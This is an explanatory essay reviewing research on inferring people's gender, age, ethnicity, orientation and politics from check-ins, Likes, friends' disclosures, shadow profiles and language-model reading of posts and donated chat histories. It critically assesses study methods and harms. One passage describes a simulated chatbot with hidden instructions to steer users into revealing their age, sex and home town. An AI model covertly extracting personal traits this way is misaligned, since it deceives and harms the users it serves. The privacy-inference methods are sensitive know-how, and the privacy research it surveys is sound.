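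An invented example shows how much difference this can make. Half of all check-ins are by women. Sam, a test user, has checked in at a library at 7 p.m. and a gym at 7 a.m. The only other check-in at the library is by a woman, Ana, and the only other one at the gym is by a man, Ben.

| Whose labels count | Library's score | Gym's score | Where walks from Sam lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's, and Sam's label is "woman" | 0.69 | 0 | Always to the library, and so to Ana |
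| Everyone's, and Sam's label is "man" | 0 | 0.69 | Always to the gym, and so to Ben |
| Only Ana's and Ben's | 0.69 | 0.69 | Equally often to each |

Sam's check-ins are the same in every row. When the walks use Sam's label, they lead only to people of the same gender, and Sam's vector ends up close to theirs. When they don't, the two check-ins cancel out and the model has no basis for inferring Sam's gender. Robin has no label, so only the last row could apply to Robin. A platform that tried DeepCity on people like Robin might find it far less accurate than the published score.

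In a crowd of hundreds, one person's label would barely change the score. But the New York data had 54,961 places and 24 hours, or about 100 possible place-hours for every active user, and many of them must have had very few labelled visitors. (Using the test users' check-ins, without their labels, is harmless. A platform has everyone's check-ins anyway.)

The results fit this explanation quite well. The table gives the AUC for gender from both versions of the paper.

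| Method | Labels shape the user vectors? | New York | Los Angeles | London |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCity | Yes | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| DeepCity without the hour | Yes | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Unweighted walk | No | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| L2P, 2016 version | No | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| L2P, 2017 version | No | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.73 |

The unweighted walk uses the same users, places and hours as DeepCity and leaves out only the skew scores, so nearly all of DeepCity's advantage comes from the step that uses the labels. Pang and Zhang conclude that the weighting works as intended, by steering the walks away from metro stations and offices. That idea is sensible, and some of the gain is probably real.

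They also take the drop from 0.95 to about 0.82 when the hour is removed as evidence that time matters. Leakage would produce the same drop, because merging a venue's hours puts more people in each node and dilutes each person's own label. The unweighted walk also used the hours and scored no higher than 0.68.

Leakage could also help explain why age improved less than gender. With two equal groups, a place-hour shared by one man and one woman scores 0, so the walks never go there. With three equal groups, a place-hour shared by two people of different ages still scores 0.41, compared with 1.10 for two people of the same age. So the walks would go to the visitor of the same age only about 73% of the time. For age, the unweighted walk had a macro-F1 of 0.34 or 0.35, barely better than chance.

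A shorter version, by Pang and Zhang (2017) for the ICWSM conference, repeats the definition of the score and the sentence about splitting the learned features, so it does not settle the matter. Two checks would settle it, but neither version reports either one. The first is to recalculate the scores, walks and vectors for each split using only the training users' labels. The second is to shuffle the gender labels at random and run everything again. A sound procedure would then give an AUC of about 0.5, and a much higher AUC would have to come from leakage.

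In the 2017 version, L2P's AUC rises from 0.65 to 0.85 in New York and from 0.65 to 0.83 in Los Angeles, while the other methods' scores stay the same. The paper doesn't explain the increase, which is a reason for some caution. Still, L2P builds its user rows without using anyone's gender, so it doesn't have DeepCity's problem. Its 2017 scores, 0.73 to 0.85, seem a better guide than 0.95 to how much active Instagram users' check-ins reveal about their gender, which is still a substantial amount.

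### Movement data in 2025 and 2026

Recent studies of travel and phone records find a much weaker link between movement and gender. *On Predicting Sociodemographics from Mobility Signals* (Uğurel, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses travel surveys from the Seattle area, covering about 16,600 people in 2017, 2019 and 2023. The surveys are a good test because they record participants' age and gender, as well as the purpose of each trip, the means of transport and who came along, none of which raw phone data contain directly.

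Even with these details, the best AUC for gender was 0.63. The most accurate model was right 55% of the time, compared with about 49% for calling everyone a woman. Men cycled more and travelled alone more often, and women made more trips for shopping and errands, but no single feature had a correlation with gender above 0.08. When the team trained on the first two surveys and tested on the third, the AUC fell to 0.57. A model that a company trained a few years ago may therefore have lost much of its small advantage over chance.

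Age was easier to infer. The best AUC across six age groups was 0.85, but the best accuracy was only 53%, when about 31% of people were in the largest group. The AUC can be high despite the modest accuracy because it averages six separate tests, each distinguishing one group from all the others. Some of these tests are probably easy, since the surveys include children under 12 and the share of trips to school was the strongest clue to age. Telling a 30-year-old from a 40-year-old is probably harder.

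Passive phone tracking gives similar results for gender and worse ones for age. *What Personal Information Improves LLM-Based Next-Location Prediction?* used a week of tracking data from 5,000 residents of Shenzhen. It reports AUCs of 0.559 for gender, as cited in the previous section, and 0.555 for whether someone was 40 or older. According to the paper, richer data on the sequence of visits might reveal more.

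Older studies sometimes report far higher figures. The 2019 review *Computational Socioeconomics* cites a method that classified gender from phone GPS data with 86% accuracy. An accuracy figure means little without the share of men in the sample. Uğurel and colleagues also warn that models in this field often do well on one dataset but fail on another.

The Seattle and Shenzhen results don't show that L2P's result on Instagram was a fluke. A check-in names a particular venue, while the Seattle data recorded only a trip's purpose, such as shopping or exercise, and the Shenzhen features left out which venues people visited. People also choose what to tag. A football fan who posts from the stadium but never from the supermarket is sharing the more revealing visits. Six months of deliberate posts may therefore reveal more about Robin's gender than a week of silent tracking would.

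Pang and Zhang justify these inferences partly by their use in recommendations. A platform that knows a user is a woman could suggest places that other women like. The Shenzhen study tested something close to this by having a large language model rank 100 places where a person might go next. Given six days of the person's movements, the model put the right place first 18.5% of the time. Adding the person's true age, gender, occupation and income raised this to 19.0%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Adding someone else's details instead made the ranking about five points worse than adding none. For this purpose at least, a platform that already had a user's history would gain almost nothing from a correct demographic guess and would lose accuracy from a wrong one. Transport planners have a better case for inferring demographics, since they want to know whether a new bus line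 reaches the people who need it, and phone records alone don't show who is travelling.

### Inference without labelled users

L2P and DeepCity need thousands of users whose traits are already known. In *HiCoTraj* (2025), Xie, Jiao and colleagues tried to do without them by relying on what language models already associate with different ways of life. Their program turns a week of movements into a written diary with venue names, times and activities, plus a summary of habits. It then prompts the model in three stages, first to list facts from the diary, then to interpret them as habits, such as a preference for cheap shops, and finally to pick a demographic group and explain the choice.

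The team tested two small open models, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B. Choosing among four age groups, Mistral was right 44.2% of the time and Qwen 36.6%. Both did worse on income (at most 29% across six groups) and education (at most 25% across five). A conventional model that the team trained on labelled data scored between about 41% and 68%, depending on the trait and the amount of training data, so it always beat both models on income and education.

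The abstract describes the data as real-world, but the 6,000 "people" came from NUMOSIM, a synthetic dataset. The simulator's designers determined how age relates to movement in that data. A language model may score well because its output matches their assumptions about how old people live, or badly because its output reflects real behaviour that the simulator left out. The scores are therefore weak evidence in either direction about how exposed real users are. Much stronger language models were also available by late 2026. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, supported the work, which suggests that interest in unlabelled traces extends beyond advertisers and planners.

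Another approach replaces individual labels with population statistics. *Learning Demographic-Conditioned Mobility Trajectories with Aggregate Supervision* (2026) aims to learn how each demographic group moves, using unlabelled individual traces, the demographic make-up of each region and some regional averages. The principle is simple algebra. Suppose the average trip is 3 km in a region where 80% of people are old and 20% young, and 6 km in a region with the reverse mix. If each group travels the same way in both regions, the old must average 2 km and the young 7 km, since 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 7 = 3 and 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 7 = 6.

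The method's weak point is its assumption that a group behaves the same way everywhere. Old people in a dense city may travel differently from old people in a suburb, and a difference due to place would then appear in the results as a difference due to age. The paper's aim is to generate realistic movements for each group, not to label individuals. But combined with the base rates and Bayes' rule, a model of how each group moves also gives the probability that a particular trace belongs to an old person or a young one. A company could then estimate Robin's age even if no user had ever told it their age.

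## Facebook Likes, friends and the people who disclosed nothing

The pages Robin has liked can be used for the same kind of estimate as the places Robin has tagged. Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, tested this on Facebook, where a Like is a click that records approval of a page, photo or post. Likes were public by default at the time. The study used data from 58,466 volunteers from the United States, who shared their profiles and Likes through myPersonality, an app with psychological tests.

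Age and gender labels came from the volunteers' own profiles. For ethnicity, the researchers looked at the profile pictures of 7,000 randomly chosen users and labelled 73% of them Caucasian, 14% African American and 13% other. These labels therefore record perceived ethnicity, as in the Columbia study of Instagram.

### From 55,814 Likes to 100 numbers

The team arranged the Likes in a table with a row for each user and a column for each of 55,814 liked items. A cell contains 1 if the user liked the item and 0 otherwise. Only about 10 million of the 3.3 billion cells, or 0.3%, contain a 1.

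Singular value decomposition (SVD) compresses this table, much as tensor factorisation compressed the check-ins in L2P. It approximates the cell for user i and item j as

cell(i, j) ≈ sum over k of U(i, k) × s(k) × V(j, k)

where U holds a row of numbers for each user, V holds one for each item, and s(k) is the strength of pattern k. The team kept the 100 strongest patterns, so 100 numbers replaced each user's 55,814 cells. Two users who share no Likes can still have similar rows in U if many other people like both users' pages.

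A regression then turns the 100 numbers into a prediction. For age, the formula is

age = α + β1 × C1 + … + β100 × C100

where the Cs are the user's numbers and the regression learns α and the βs from labelled users. For gender and ethnicity, the team used logistic regression, as DeepCity did. It fitted each model on nine-tenths of the labelled users and tested it on the rest, ten times over. SVD sees only Likes, never labels, so it can't leak the test users' traits in the way that DeepCity's skew scores may have done.

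The AUC was 0.95 for telling African American from Caucasian users and 0.93 for gender. Kosinski and colleagues describe the first result as correct classification "in 95% of cases", but each case is a pair of users, one from each group. Under the bell-curve assumption used for the Columbia study, a cutoff midway between the two groups would classify about 88% of each group correctly. With 14 African American users for every 73 Caucasian ones, about 58% of the users flagged as African American would be African American. That is still a strong result for a list of liked pages. The test compared only these two groups, so it doesn't show how well Likes identify Hispanic or Asian users.

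The correlation between predicted and actual age was 0.75. The volunteers' average age was 25.6, with a standard deviation of 10 years, so predictions would typically miss by about 6.6 years, compared with 10 years for guessing the average every time. This is accurate enough to tell most teenagers from most 40-year-olds, but not to tell a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old.

### Likes that don't state the trait

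Few of the Likes that help to predict a trait are explicitly about that trait. Fewer than 5% of the users whom Kosinski and colleagues labelled gay had liked an explicitly gay page, such as "Being Gay". A model that relied on such pages would miss nearly all of these users, so predictions have to draw on popular pages that are only mildly informative, such as Britney Spears and *Desperate Housewives*. Similarly, users who liked Hello Kitty were slightly younger than average and more likely to be African American.

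These mild clues add up, as they did with Robin's gym. If 4% of men are gay, five Likes that are each twice as common among gay men as among other men could raise the probability that a man is gay to as much as 57%, though overlap between the Likes would reduce the gain. A man who avoided every gay page could therefore still receive a high score, and he would have no obvious way to tell which of his Likes raised it.

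The team also tested how many Likes a model needs, using data from 500 users who each had at least 300. A single random Like gave better predictions than chance, and each further Like improved them less than the one before. The median volunteer had 68 Likes.

### Homophily

Robin could delete every Like and still have friends who state their own traits. Those traits are clues to Robin's because similar people tend to form ties with each other, a pattern called homophily.

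Suppose 20% of users belong to a group G. On average, half of a member's friends are also members, compared with one in eight of a non-member's. Robin has ten friends. Eight of them have disclosed whether they belong to G, and four of those eight do. Each friend in G is four times as likely if Robin is a member (50% against 12.5%), and each friend outside G is 0.57 times as likely (50% against 87.5%). Robin's starting odds of membership are 1 to 4, so the new odds are

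1/4 × 4⁴ × 0.57⁴ ≈ 6.8

or a probability of about 87%. The calculation treats each friend as separate evidence, which is generous, because friends often know each other through the same school or job.

The result depends on what Robin's friends disclose. If the method flags everyone whose probability of membership exceeds 50%, then among 1,000 people with eight disclosing friends each, it finds about 127 of the 200 members and wrongly flags about 9 of the 800 non-members. If the same people behaved identically but had only two disclosing friends each, it would find only 50 members.

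### Inferring traits from friends who disclose them

In *You Are Who You Know*, Mislove, Viswanath and colleagues (2010) tested this kind of inference on real friendships. They collected the Facebook network of Rice University in Texas and looked up the students in the university's directories, which gave them the true year of entry, major and residential college (a dormitory with its own social life) for 1,220 undergraduates with 43,208 friendships among them. They could then hide a trait for most of the students and test whether they could infer it from the network.

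The researchers measured homophily as "affinity", the share of friendships in which both people have the same value of a trait, divided by the share expected if the trait were randomly assigned. Among the undergraduates, affinity was 4.49 for college, 2.33 for major and 1.97 for year. In a second dataset, of 63,731 Facebook profiles from New Orleans, it was 53.2 for high school.

Affinity is hard to compare across traits because its maximum depends on the number of groups. The ratio can be very large when there are hundreds of schools, since random pairs seldom match, but it can't exceed 2 when there are two equal groups, since half of random pairs match. Affinity for the invented group G is only about 1.18, yet Robin's friends still raised the estimate from 20% to 87%.

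To find the rest of a group, the program starts with the known members, A, and repeatedly adds whichever user most increases the score

C = inside / (inside + outside) − a / (a + b)

where "inside" counts friendships within A and "outside" counts those between A and everyone else. The second term is the value expected by chance, with a and b counting the friendships that touch A and the rest of the network. Suppose A has 30 inside friendships and 10 outside, and there are 150 among everyone else. The score is 0.75 − 0.20, or 0.55. Adding someone with six friends in A and one elsewhere would raise it to 0.67. Someone with one friend in A and eight elsewhere would lower it to 0.41, so the program would leave that person out. It stops when nobody else would raise the score.

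Given 20% of a college's members, the program found more than 80% of the others, and more than 95% of its guesses were right. It also did well on year of entry once it had 20% to 30% of the names. Year of entry is a clue to age, because most undergraduates who start in the same year are about the same age. The program failed on majors, whose students did not form tight clusters of friends.

The colleges were an easy case because Rice houses and feeds each college's students together. It assigns them at random, so the friendships came from living together and not from any earlier similarity. In New Orleans, where traits came from users' own profiles, only 92 of 7,203 groups formed clusters that the team considered strong enough to test. Given a quarter of those groups' members, the program found about 75% of the rest with a precision of 35%. The true precision may be higher, because the team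 could not check guesses about people who, like Robin, had left the field blank, and counted those guesses as wrong.

The study did not try to infer race, and the team gives "sex: female" as an example of a group they would not expect to form a dense cluster. But friendships can reveal gender in another way. *Bias and variance in the social structure of gender* (2017) found that some people have friends overwhelmingly of one gender, whatever their own gender is. If 90% of Ana's friends are women, then a friend of hers who states no gender is probably a woman. This pattern, which the paper calls monophily, makes people resemble their friends' friends in gender, but not necessarily their friends.

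### Shadow profiles

A person with no account can also have friends on a network. Many apps ask new users to upload their phone's contact list, which includes people who never joined. A company could use such data to build a shadow profile, a record of someone based on information that other people supply. In 2013 a Facebook bug exposed the email addresses and phone numbers of about 6 million users to their friends. According to Science News' *On social media, privacy is no longer a personal choice*, some users then found phone numbers in their profiles that they had never given Facebook and that it had taken from their friends' contact lists.

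Friends had handed over those numbers directly. In *One Plus One Makes Three (for Social Networks)*, Horvát, Hanselmann and colleagues (2012) showed that contact lists can also be used to infer facts about outsiders, by predicting which non-members knew each other. In *Leaking privacy and shadow profiles in online social networks*, Garcia (2017) asked whether non-members' personal traits could be inferred too.

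Garcia used the public archive of Friendster, a defunct social network, for what he calls a historical audit. His slides, *Complex Privacy in Online Social Networks*, describe a sample of 3 million public profiles from the site's first 20 million users. He picks an earlier date, treats everyone who joined after it as a non-user, and tries to predict their sexual orientation and relationship status from friends who were already members. He then checks the predictions against the profiles these people later filled in.

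Predictions improved as the network grew and as more members shared their contacts, and the two effects multiplied, probably because both determine how many friendships the company can see. If someone has 20 friends, half of whom have joined, and half of those share their contacts, the company can see five of the friendships. If both proportions rise to 80%, it can see about 13.

*Online Privacy as a Collective Phenomenon* (Sarigol, Garcia and Schweitzer, 2014), an earlier study of Friendster, sorted people into six combinations of gender and sexual orientation. In a run where 60% of people were on the site and 90% of those shared their contacts, the program correctly classified 52% of the people who were not on the site but had at least one friend who was. Guessing "straight man" every time would have done nearly as well, because straight men made up 47% of the people in the six categories.

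Some groups were also more exposed than others. In a separate test on members whose orientation the team had hidden, precision for lesbian users reached 60%, but recall stayed between 2% and 4%. For every 1,000 lesbian users, the program would find 40 at best, along with about 27 people who weren't lesbian. As other members disclosed more, accuracy rose much faster for gay men than for straight men. On Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the trend from no disclosure to full disclosure was a rise of 0.24 for gay men and 0.02 for straight men.

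In *Collective aspects of privacy in the Twitter social network*, Garcia, Goel and colleagues (2018) repeated the audit on a live network. They predicted each person's city as the most common one among friends who had joined Twitter earlier and had used its phone app, which the team took as a sign that those friends had shared their contacts. The median error was 68.7 km, compared with 6,308.9 km for a random selection of users, and the predicted city was correct 32% of the time. A city is a much weaker clue to race than a census tract, so this result doesn't mean Twitter could have inferred outsiders' race.

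None of these audits tested race or age by itself. They have no data on people who never joined, since every "non-user" later opened an account. Someone who never joins may have fewer friends on the site or a less typical circle of friends. Garcia told Science News that the results show platforms could build such profiles, not that they do.

### The tyranny of the minority

Kosinski and colleagues hoped that transparency and control would let users balance the benefits and risks for themselves. The shadow-profile studies cast doubt on this, because users can't control what their friends disclose. Researchers call this problem interdependent privacy, which *IDP-Bench* (2026) defines as one person's privacy depending on other people's decisions to share data.

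Sometimes one person's consent directly exposes their friends' data. *Detrimental network effects in privacy* examines the app that collected data about its users and their Facebook friends and supplied it to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Using a model, the paper estimates that 270,000 installations were enough to reach 68 million US profiles, or about 250 per installation.

Barocas and Nissenbaum argue in *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections* that even strangers' consent can be enough to reveal a trait someone hasn't disclosed. In their example, a small number of customers told the US retailer Target they were pregnant by joining its baby shower registry. Analysts identified the distinctive pattern in these customers' purchases, then looked for it among everyone else. Barocas and Nissenbaum call this the "tyranny of the minority", because a few people's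 willingness to disclose a trait takes away the choice to withhold it from everyone who shares their observable habits. Refusing to disclose protects a person less as the group that does disclose becomes more representative.

A platform can estimate how common a tag is among women and men from a small sample of users who state their gender. Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men do so, and 6% of the women and 2% of the men have tagged Robin's gym. Those estimates would usually be within about 1.5 percentage points of the true figure for women and 0.9 for men, whether the platform has two million users or two billion. Inference from friends needs much wider disclosure. If 1% of people disclosed, a user with 200 friends, about the median in the Facebook study, would have only about two friends who had disclosed.

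The argument depends on Robin's habits being observable, so requiring consent to collect Likes or locations can still protect people in a way that declining to state their gender can't. It also depends on people who disclose resembling those who don't, and defenders of these methods can challenge it on this weak point.

### Weak estimates and untypical people

Defenders reply that an estimate is only a probability, and often a poor one for unusual people. The evidence supports this. In the invented group G, the method misses 73 of the 200 members because too few of their disclosing friends belong to the group. Kosinski and colleagues distinguished gay from straight men with an AUC of 0.88, but only 4.3% of the men in their sample were labelled gay. For every 1,000 men, under the same bell-curve assumption as before, a midway cutoff would flag 34 of the 43 gay men and 194 of the 957 straight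 men, so about 85% of the men flagged would be straight.

Accuracy may be lower still for people who withhold the trait. A man who keeps his orientation private may also avoid the friends and pages that would reveal it. About 55% of the Friendster users in the 2014 study listed no romantic interest in either gender, and the team excluded them from the test because it had no answers to check guesses against. Instead, it simulated secrecy by hiding the answers of users who had given them.

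But the method's low accuracy does little to protect people. It correctly identifies the members of G it finds 93% of the time, and they can't opt out by being more secretive, since they have already disclosed nothing. They also can't easily tell whether their friends make them typical. The people it gets wrong haven't consented either. Kosinski and colleagues warn that even an incorrect prediction could threaten someone's freedom or life, and give the example of a retailer's vouchers wrongly suggesting to a family that an unmarried woman is pregnant.

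Some privacy researchers reply differently, arguing that learning a general pattern wrongs nobody. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* points out that if privacy means an observer learns nothing new about a person, discovering that smoking causes cancer violates the privacy of every smoker. Differential privacy, a mathematical standard for releasing statistics, instead limits how much the results can change when one person's record is added or removed. *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, a response by experts in the field to a paper on the US census, makes the same point in its title.

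This seems right about publishing the pattern. A ban on all such learning would rule out most medical research, and Robin has no special claim over the fact that women tag a certain gym more often. It is less persuasive about the next step, when a company applies the pattern to Robin's account and acts on the result. A doctor who knows that smoking causes cancer hasn't wronged smokers, but they might reasonably object if an insurer guessed from shopping records who smokes and charged them more. Differential privacy doesn't address that objection, because it protects Robin's contribution to the data, not how the company later treats Robin.

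Barocas and Nissenbaum would therefore keep consent. They compare it with medical research, where a review board must approve a study's risks and benefits before anyone asks a patient to sign a form. In Robin's case, that would mean deciding whether a company may guess users' race at all, and for what purposes, before asking what each user has agreed to.

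## Language models that infer age and gender from chats and posts

Anyone who has Robin's posts can put them into a prompt for a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, and ask for Robin's likely age and gender. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) was the first large demonstration of this. In one example, a user complained about getting stuck at a junction while waiting for a "hook turn". GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, inferred that the user was in Melbourne, a city known for that manoeuvre.

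### Reddit comments in 2023

The team sampled 520 public profiles from Reddit, a site of topic forums, with 5,814 comments written between 2012 and early 2016. Team members read every profile and labelled up to eight traits, including age, sex, income and location. They also rated how certain they were of each label and how hard it was to work out. Then they combined each user's comments with a fixed set of instructions and sent them to nine language models, none of which they had trained for the task.

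GPT-4 matched 85.5% of the labels overall, 97.8% of those for sex and 78.3% of those for age. The readers had spent 112 hours on the job, or about 13 minutes per profile. The team estimated that the models did it 240 times faster and at a hundredth of the cost.

These scores describe the users whose traits were easiest for people to infer. The team scored a trait only if the human reader was at least "quite certain" of it, which left 279 of the 520 profiles for sex and 120 for age. The readers' labels are also inferences, so the scores measure how often GPT-4 agreed with confident readers, who may sometimes have been wrong.

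Some comments stated the trait outright, leaving GPT-4 little to infer. To test how much this affected accuracy, the team ran the comments through commercial software that blanks out ages, places, dates and similar details. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85.0% to 43.9% on the easiest labels, but only from 77.9% to 64.2% on labels of medium difficulty. The model could still use context that the software had left in, such as regional slang.

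Staab and colleagues also simulated a chatbot with hidden instructions to steer the conversation until it could guess a user's age, sex and home town. It guessed sex correctly 67.9% of the time and age 49.6%. GPT-4 played both the chatbot and the users, so this is weak evidence about how much real people would reveal.

### Inference without a training set

L2P and the method from the Facebook study both needed labelled users, but with a language model a company only needs to name the trait in the prompt. The same request works on forum posts, emails or, as Xie and colleagues tried, a written diary of someone's movements. A company that doesn't much care about accuracy can skip checking the answers.

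Using a language model instead of training a classifier seems to sacrifice little accuracy, at least for politics. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, asked GPT-4o to guess the stated party of 3,511 users of a debating site from a single argument. Its macro-F1 was 0.65, compared with 0.61 for the best classifier the team trained on labelled posts and about 0.5 for random guessing.

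A user's combined posts are stronger evidence than a single argument, which is weak on its own. On Reddit, the team studied forums about subjects other than politics. GPT-4o's macro-F1 was 0.61 when it read one user's comments from one forum, and 0.80 when the team combined each user's forums and kept only the guesses in which the model reported the most confidence. The Reddit labels came from people's activity in two partisan forums, so these users may have been easier to classify than people with milder views.

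Small trained classifiers can also infer age and gender from text. In *Hidden Signals in Language*, Agarwalla and Sayer (2026) trained some on labelled Reddit comments and compared them with a baseline that always guesses the most common answer. The average gain in macro-F1 over that baseline was 0.25 for gender, 0.24 for being under 25, and between 0.20 and 0.23 for four personality traits. These averages probably overstate how well the classifiers work in general, because Agarwalla and Sayer kept only the combinations of trait and forum that had looked promising in early runs.

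### Donated ChatGPT histories

Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, deal better with the Reddit test's two weaknesses, the readers' labels and the stated traits. They paid ChatGPT users to donate their complete chat histories and analysed 1,057 of them: 456 from India, 206 from Nigeria, 205 from Brazil and 190 from Pakistan. Age and country came from a survey. Gender came from the crowdwork platform where they recruited the donors, which allowed only "male" and "female".

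They first used Llama-3.3-70B, a freely downloadable model from Meta, to check what people had disclosed. It flagged 34.5% of 1.24 million messages as containing personal information, most often about work, education or habits. That figure is probably somewhat high, because they prompted the model to assume that whatever users asked about applied to them. Age accounted for only 1.5% of the flagged messages and gender for 0.3%. Like Robin, most people seldom mention their gender to a chatbot, perhaps because a question about a spreadsheet doesn't call for it.

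For the inference test, the same model removed every message in which it found users describing their own age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. The filter may have missed many revealing messages, because its written rules cover phrases such as "as a mother" but don't mention partners or pregnancy. A message about a husband, for example, could have stayed in.

The paper is also inconsistent about whether place names were removed. According to the introduction, software removed them, but the methods section describes that software as a tool for the disclosure check, used only on English messages. Any city names left in would make country much easier to guess, but should affect the gender result less.

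Llama then read what was left, wrote two or three sentences of reasoning, and gave an answer. It chose from four age brackets and two genders, and named a country without a list. Zaman and Garimella compared it with a baseline that always guesses the largest group and with XGBoost, a classifier built from many small decision trees. They trained XGBoost on the word use, writing style and topics of labelled users from the same study. The table gives the weighted F1 scores.

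| Trait | Largest group | Trained XGBoost | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

Llama did best on all three traits (country, gender and age), but by very different margins. For age, it beat the trained classifier by only 0.03, so its main advantage there is that it needs no labelled training data. Weighted F1 favours large groups. Macro-F1, which counts every group equally, was 0.84 for country, 0.72 for gender and only 0.38 for age.

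These scores are well below GPT-4's 97.8% for sex and 78.3% for age on Reddit. The models, languages and countries differ, but much of the gap probably comes from the choice of users. Staab and colleagues scored only people whose traits a reader could tell from their posts, whereas the donors' labels didn't depend on what they had written.

A stronger model would probably narrow the gap. In trial runs of 100 predictions per trait, a small version of Llama got gender right 62% of the time and the 70B version 76%. The leading models of late 2026 are far more capable than either. Some of them may refuse the request, although refusals were rare in 2023, when Google's models refused 10.7% of the Reddit prompts and Anthropic's refused 2.8%.

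### How much of a history the model needs

Zaman and Garimella repeated every prediction 20 times, first with the earliest 5% of a person's messages, then 10%, and so on. With only 5%, weighted F1 was already 0.71 for gender, 0.70 for country and 0.41 for age. The other 95% of the messages added 0.05 for gender. For Brazilians, more messages made the country predictions worse. The model identified 94% of them correctly after a quarter of their messages and 81% after all of their messages.

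The study also reports that the model needed only 5% of the median user's history before its answer for gender was right and stayed right. This figure overstates how quickly chats reveal gender. It leaves out users for whom the model never settled on the right answer, and a program that always answered "male" would also need only 5% of each man's history.

### Women read as men, and older users read as young

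Given the full histories, Llama correctly classified 181 of the 360 women and 89% of the men. It classified 165 women as men and presumably gave no usable answer for the other 14.

This makes "female" a much more informative answer than "male". Llama classified 50% of the women and 8% of the men as female, so that answer multiplies the odds that a user is a woman by about six. It classified 89% of the men and 46% of the women as male, so that answer only about doubles the odds that a user is a man. If Robin were equally likely to be a woman or a man beforehand, "female" would raise the probability that Robin is a woman to about 86%, while "male" would raise the probability that Robin is a man to only about 66%.

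Age followed a similar pattern, with accuracy falling in each older group. The model placed 69% of users aged 18 to 24 in the right bracket, 51% of those aged 25 to 34, and 35% of those aged 35 to 44. Of the 59 users aged 45 or over, it placed one correctly halfway through the histories and none by the end.

Llama correctly identified the country of 95% of Indian users, 81% of Brazilians, 75% of Nigerians and 53% of Pakistanis. Of its 200 or so wrong answers, 98 placed users in the United States and 15 in the United Kingdom, neither of which was in the study. The precision figures imply that about 60 more placed people from the other three countries in India. Zaman and Garimella therefore overstate slightly when they write, at one point, that the model took a quarter of the Nigerians and half of the Pakistanis for Americans or Britons. It misplaced about 140 people from those two countries,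 but it put only 113 people from all four countries in the United States or Britain.

### The four stereotypes

To find out why, Zaman and Garimella read 600 of the explanations that Llama had written before its answers. Four assumptions kept recurring:

- Technical subjects, such as Linux, programming and finance, suggest a man.
- Technical skill suggests someone in a Western country.
- Fluent English, without local words or currencies, suggests an American.
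- Modern software and current interests suggest someone young.

A 50-year-old Pakistani woman who asks about network security in good English could trigger all four. Brazilians were partly protected from the third because most of them wrote in Portuguese. Some of the users over 45 whom the model mistook for younger people had discussed 3D-modelling software.

The model's explanations do not prove how it reached its answers. Research cited in the study has found that language models can give reasons that had little to do with the result. Some of the same errors would also occur if the model tended to answer "male" whenever it had little evidence. A more direct test would change only the topic of a message and check whether the answer changed. Still, most of the errors are in the direction that the four assumptions predict, which gives them some support.

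An assumption of this kind can raise the overall score. If most people who ask about Linux are men, guessing "male" for all of them will usually be right. But it will be wrong for every woman who asks, and reading more of her messages may not correct the error, because each new question about Linux looks like more evidence that she is a man. This may be why the share of women Llama recognised as women rose only from 46% after a quarter of their messages to 50% after all of them.

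Zaman and Garimella argue that the model harms people who fit its assumptions by revealing traits they never stated, and harms people who don't fit by misclassifying them. How bad the second harm is depends on how the guess is used, which the study didn't measure. A woman who sees adverts for men's shoes loses little, and may be glad the guess was wrong. A wrong guess matters more when it affects who sees a job advert or, as with ChatGPT's own age estimates, which protections a user gets.

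### Chats compared with searches and videos

Of the Indian donors, 212 also shared their Google searches, YouTube searches and lists of YouTube videos watched. Zaman and Garimella gave Llama each type of record separately and asked it to infer six traits. The table again gives weighted F1.

| Trait | Google searches | YouTube searches | YouTube videos | ChatGPT chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
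| Age bracket | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| Education | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Religion | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Vote in 2024 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| Monthly income | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.56 |

The gender scores are much higher than the 0.76 for all four countries, but mostly because 174 of the 212 people were men. Always guessing "male" would already give a weighted F1 of about 0.74. Llama recognised 20 of the 38 women from their chats, 23 from their Google searches, 22 from their YouTube searches and 18 from the videos they had watched. The best and worst sources differ by only five women, too few to rank the sources with confidence.

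Religion raises the same problem, and the study gives no baseline for it. If four in five of these donors were Hindu, always guessing "Hindu" would score 0.71, the same as Llama scored with the chats. The 0.83 from YouTube searches would be a real improvement, but some of those searches, such as one for how to perform the Muslim prayer, come close to disclosing the person's religion.

Language models inferred age, education and voting best from chats. Zaman and Garimella suggest this is because people describe their circumstances at more length to a chatbot than in a search, where they state a need in a few words. That is plausible, and chats had a fairly large lead on age, but no source led to a correct age for any of the 18 people aged 45 or over.

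The model's explanations for the search records also contained stereotypes. It treated searches for skincare, bridal wear and recipes as female, and searches for cricket, Linux and vehicle repairs as male. It therefore tended to misjudge the gender of women who had looked up motorcycles or whiskey and men who had looked up romantic songs or crafts.

### Photos, contacts and calendars

In *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026) built an app, Priva-See, to find out what an advertiser might learn from phone data that search engines can't reach. About 465 people in the United States installed the app and gave it access to their contacts, calendar, current location and photos. The app picked out ten photos that seemed likely to be revealing, such as screenshots and anything in a folder named "private" or "secret". Two open models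 drafted inferences from these photos and the other data, and a further step selected the five for each person that seemed most sensitive, specific and accurate.

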